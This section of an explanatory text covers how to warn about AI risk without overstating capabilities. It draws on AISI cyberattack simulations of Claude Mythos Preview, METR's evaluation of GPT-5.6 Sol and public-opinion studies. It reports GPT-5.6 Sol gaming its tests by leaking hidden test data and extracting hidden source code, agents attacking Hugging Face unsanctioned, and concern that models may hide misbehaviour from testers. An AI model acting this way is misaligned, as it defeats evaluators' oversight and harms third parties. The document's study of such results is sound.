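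Some evidence does bear on control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their makers hadn't intended and wouldn't have allowed, which should worry the optimist more than any exam result. Yet people noticed and stopped them. How much this should change the 1% or 25% estimate depends on whether people would also notice and stop agents that were better at hiding what they did, and no measurement of today's systems can settle that.

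## How to warn without overstating what AI can do now

Some of the warnings scored in the last section were much easier to check than others. "AI 2027" gave dates and test scores, so its authors could compare it with what happened. The Future of Life Institute didn't say which general tasks AI was becoming human-competitive at, or how often a system had to succeed, so whether it was right is still open to argument. Anyone who wants to warn about AI without spreading hype can start by making claims specific enough that they could be proved wrong.

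A warning about an ability should tell the audience:

- which system has it, in which version and on what date
- whether somebody measured the ability or the speaker is forecasting it
- how often the system succeeded, and in how many attempts
- what the test conditions were, including any help the system got
- who ran the test, and whether the seller had a say in what they published
- what result would make the speaker more worried, or less.

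A one-sentence warning can rarely include all of this. But the speaker should know the answers, because leaving one out usually makes the system sound more capable than it is.

### Rewriting an overstated warning

Suppose a campaigner wrote this in May 2026:

> AI can now break into any company's network, and soon it will shut down the power grid.

The sentence is invented, but the campaigner could have cited real tests of Claude Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as evidence for it.

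Writing "Claude Mythos Preview" instead of "AI" avoids suggesting that the chatbot on the reader's phone can do this. The version matters too, because AISI tested two versions under the same name and the later one did better. AISI points out that a model's abilities can jump without a new release.

Writers should replace "any company's network" with "a simulated company network". AISI built the networks for its tests, and success against them doesn't show how the model would do against a real bank's network.

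"Break into" is also wrong. AISI's simulations begin after the attacker has got inside, so they don't measure whether the model can get in. Writing "take over" instead avoids claiming that it can.

Adding "in 6 of 10 attempts" keeps readers from thinking the attack always works. Ten attempts are very few, though. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 80% could easily score 6 out of 10, so the rise from 3 out of 10 in April may have been partly luck. But the later version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, so even there it failed about one time in four.

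The campaigner should then describe the conditions. The networks were small and nobody was defending them. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* also quotes AISI as specifying that the model had been "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". Without that detail, readers may imagine that the model chose its own target.

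The claim about the power grid is a forecast, so it belongs in a separate sentence. The later version completed the second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. That is some evidence that models may one day threaten power stations, but a simulated plant is very different from a national grid. Without evidence about grids, the campaigner would do better to forecast the next step that the tests do bear on, and to give a date instead of "soon". A warning that begins with "if" would commit the campaigner to even less.

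With those changes, the warning might read:

> In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the latest version of Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The network was small and undefended, the model started with access to it, and researchers had told it to attack. We expect AI models to be able to take over the networks of some well-defended companies by the end of 2027. We would worry less if the next models failed against a network with defenders, and more if a model got into a real company's network.

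Two months later, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. A campaigner who had published the last sentence and a critic who had accepted it as a fair test would both have had to take that seriously.

The new wording is much longer, which matters on a placard. A shorter one is only one word longer than the original: "An AI model took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 tests, with nobody defending it." It leaves out the model version and the starting access, which the campaigner can supply when somebody asks.

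### Three figures for one model

Sometimes even the tester can't give a single trustworthy number. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

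The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The last figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

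METR published all three figures and wrote that it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. A company seeking investors could have quoted 270 hours, a sceptic could have quoted 11.3 hours, and both would have been repeating a figure METR published. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers therefore got a usable judgement and could see how little it relied on the time horizon.

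METR was also open about the limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood that these staff were checking for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and that they shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

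METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. This is hard on a developer that has really fixed the problem, because from outside its model would look just like one that had learned to hide it. METR says testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the two apart, and outsiders seldom have that access.

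Time horizons are easy to misreport. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that a time horizon isn't how long an AI system can work alone, because the system usually finishes a task much faster than a person would. The figure is also inexact. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a different but reasonable choice of curve could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the stricter 80% horizons by up to 100%.

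### A range for 2030

Forecasts need a different kind of care, because nobody can check them by rerunning a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths to 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. On the lowest path, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. In that case, AI systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help. If progress slows, they become useful assistants. If it continues at its present rate, they can do many kinds of professional computer work that would take a person a month. On the highest path, they match or surpass people at every kind of cognitive work.

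Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and say experts don't agree on which is most likely. They are just as careful to distinguish what AI can do now from what it might do later when they discuss AI escaping human control. Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", they write, but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. A critic can accept their assessment of current systems and still dispute that those systems are improving in these areas.

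This approach's weakness is that the range excludes almost nothing. Stagnation and superhuman machines would both fit it, and a minister deciding how much to spend on preparations needs to know which is more likely. Bengio and colleagues do give odds on one important question, whether AI might soon make six years' progress in two. In a pilot study, the median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an excellent record) at 8%. More figures like these would have made the four paths more useful, even if the experts had disagreed about them.

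Their wording overstates what AI can do once. In a list of key developments near the front, they write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. In a later chapter, they explain that this means an 80% success rate, or one failure in five attempts, and add that this rate is probably too low for many professional uses.

### When caution understates an ability

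Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to advances that may not work in practice. Even a careful statement can quickly become an underestimate, as their own text shows. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and cites experts who saw an even chance that AI would score 75% on a set of FrontierMath problems by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the test's hardest tier. The text also reports that most experts agreed AI couldn't solve mathematics problems requiring novel insight. Repeating those statements today without their date understates what AI can do.

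After the first edition of their annual report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, and they published an interim update.

A writer can also understate an ability by hedging the wrong claim. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. After that result, a cautious-sounding sentence like "AI may potentially be able to assist with some aspects of cyberattacks" would have misled a network manager who was deciding whether to install security updates this week or next month. The plain past tense is more accurate for what AISI saw the model do, and "may" belongs in claims about how it would do against a defended network, which was still uncertain.

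METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, could mislead in a similar way. METR normally counts cheating as failure because it wants to know whether a model can do the work. But a model that gets at hidden source code has still succeeded at something that matters to people worried about hacking. A reporter who gave only the 11.3 hours and added that older models had done equally well would have left out the most alarming thing METR saw.

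### Accuracy and attention

A campaigner might accept all of this and reply that nobody listens to careful people. Several studies have tested which warnings move the public, and most were done by people who want such warnings to succeed.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked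 existential risk slightly higher, at fourth of the six.

This method forces people to choose, which prevents them from rating every danger as terrible. But it measures only the messages' relative strength, so a theme can come last even if most people find it compelling. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, dragged down the average for mental health. The survey didn't record whether anyone signed anything. Jobs came first, yet people in the researchers' focus groups rarely connected their worries about work with political action.

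Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want public pressure for AI regulation. They also take the risk of extinction seriously and say that early warnings of it moved them. Their main result goes against the message that persuaded them, which makes it somewhat more believable. They hope campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety testing and independent audits, which could also help prevent a catastrophe.

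Campaigners can honestly choose the theme that people care about most, as long as what they say about it is true. But claims about jobs are easy to exaggerate, and warning people that AI will soon do their work repeats what AI's sellers tell employers. Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be", and explain in the same passage that such stories lead people to think the harm is more common than it may be. A campaigner who knows this and doesn't say how common the harm is misleads the audience, even if the story is true.

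*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short text about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some texts followed one victim, and others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. People rated their concern before and after reading. Every text raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

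The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. Writers are therefore most tempted to invent a story when they have no real case to describe. The researchers did not claim that raising concern is good, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised too much concern about nuclear power. One reader doubted that their result would apply to extinction, because very specific stories of an AI takeover seem to backfire.

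Concern doesn't always lead to action either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate change, found that emotionally vivid messages about the future didn't make people more willing to act. A letter supposedly written by the reader's future child had no meaningful advantage over one from a stranger.

Some claims about persuasion are weaker than they look. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* argues for a mass movement on AI safety and reports that 79% of 100 people became more concerned after reading for about three minutes. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Wilson didn't measure concern beforehand. He asked afterwards whether the text had changed it, and offered three answers for "more concerned" but only one for "less". The four texts he compared, which ranged from a list of worried experts to a story about gradually losing control of AI, didn't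 differ significantly in their effects.

None of these studies compared an accurate warning with an exaggerated version of the same one, so we don't know how much attention a warning loses by being accurate. They also didn't ask what readers thought AI could do, though Hou and colleagues did ask about some expected abilities and found that alarming articles made people gloomier without clearly changing those expectations. For now, a campaigner who wants to be vivid can tell the story of a real person, such as Davone Jackson, who lost his chance of a home because of a faulty screening tool. The campaigner can then say how often such errors happen, or that nobody has counted them. A story about an invented victim can still be useful if its first sentence makes clear that it is invented.

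### What journalists can ask

In January 2024, many headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Half of them gave a probability of 5% or more for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The average answer was about 16%, because some people gave very high figures, so a headline based on the average would have given a number about three times as high.

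For some of the survey's questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part partly for that reason. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen or what the machines could do. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether researchers are worried. She is right, and a survey is a good way to find out. But Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk, and nobody had asked them to justify their figures.

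When Evan Hubinger or anyone else puts the chance of extinction above 10%, a reporter can ask how likely the speaker thinks the necessary technology is by a given date, and how likely it is to kill everyone if it arrives. Someone who answers 50% and 20% has given readers two claims to check, the first against trends in AI progress and the second against what we know about controlling AI systems. The reporter can then ask what evidence the speaker used for each number, what would lower it, and how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out. If the speaker can't answer, the story should describe the figure as a personal guess. Reporters can ask the same questions of a sceptic who says the chance is zero.

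Scientific American also reports that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Readers should know this, just as they should know when a company has approved a tester's report. The funding is a reason to look closely at how the researchers worded the questions.

Reporting on tests can be both accurate and lively. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the main problem in its headline and explained what a time horizon isn't. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared METR's results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. You would question such a scale, as METR questioned its own measurement. The comparison is also proportionate, since METR's two results,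 like the two weights, differ by a factor of more than 20.

Conditions are often the first thing headlines omit. In April, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* included the words "weakly defended" but not the success rate. A month later, the same site published *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency*. There were two simulations, and the model failed 4 of 10 attempts at one and 7 of 10 at the other.
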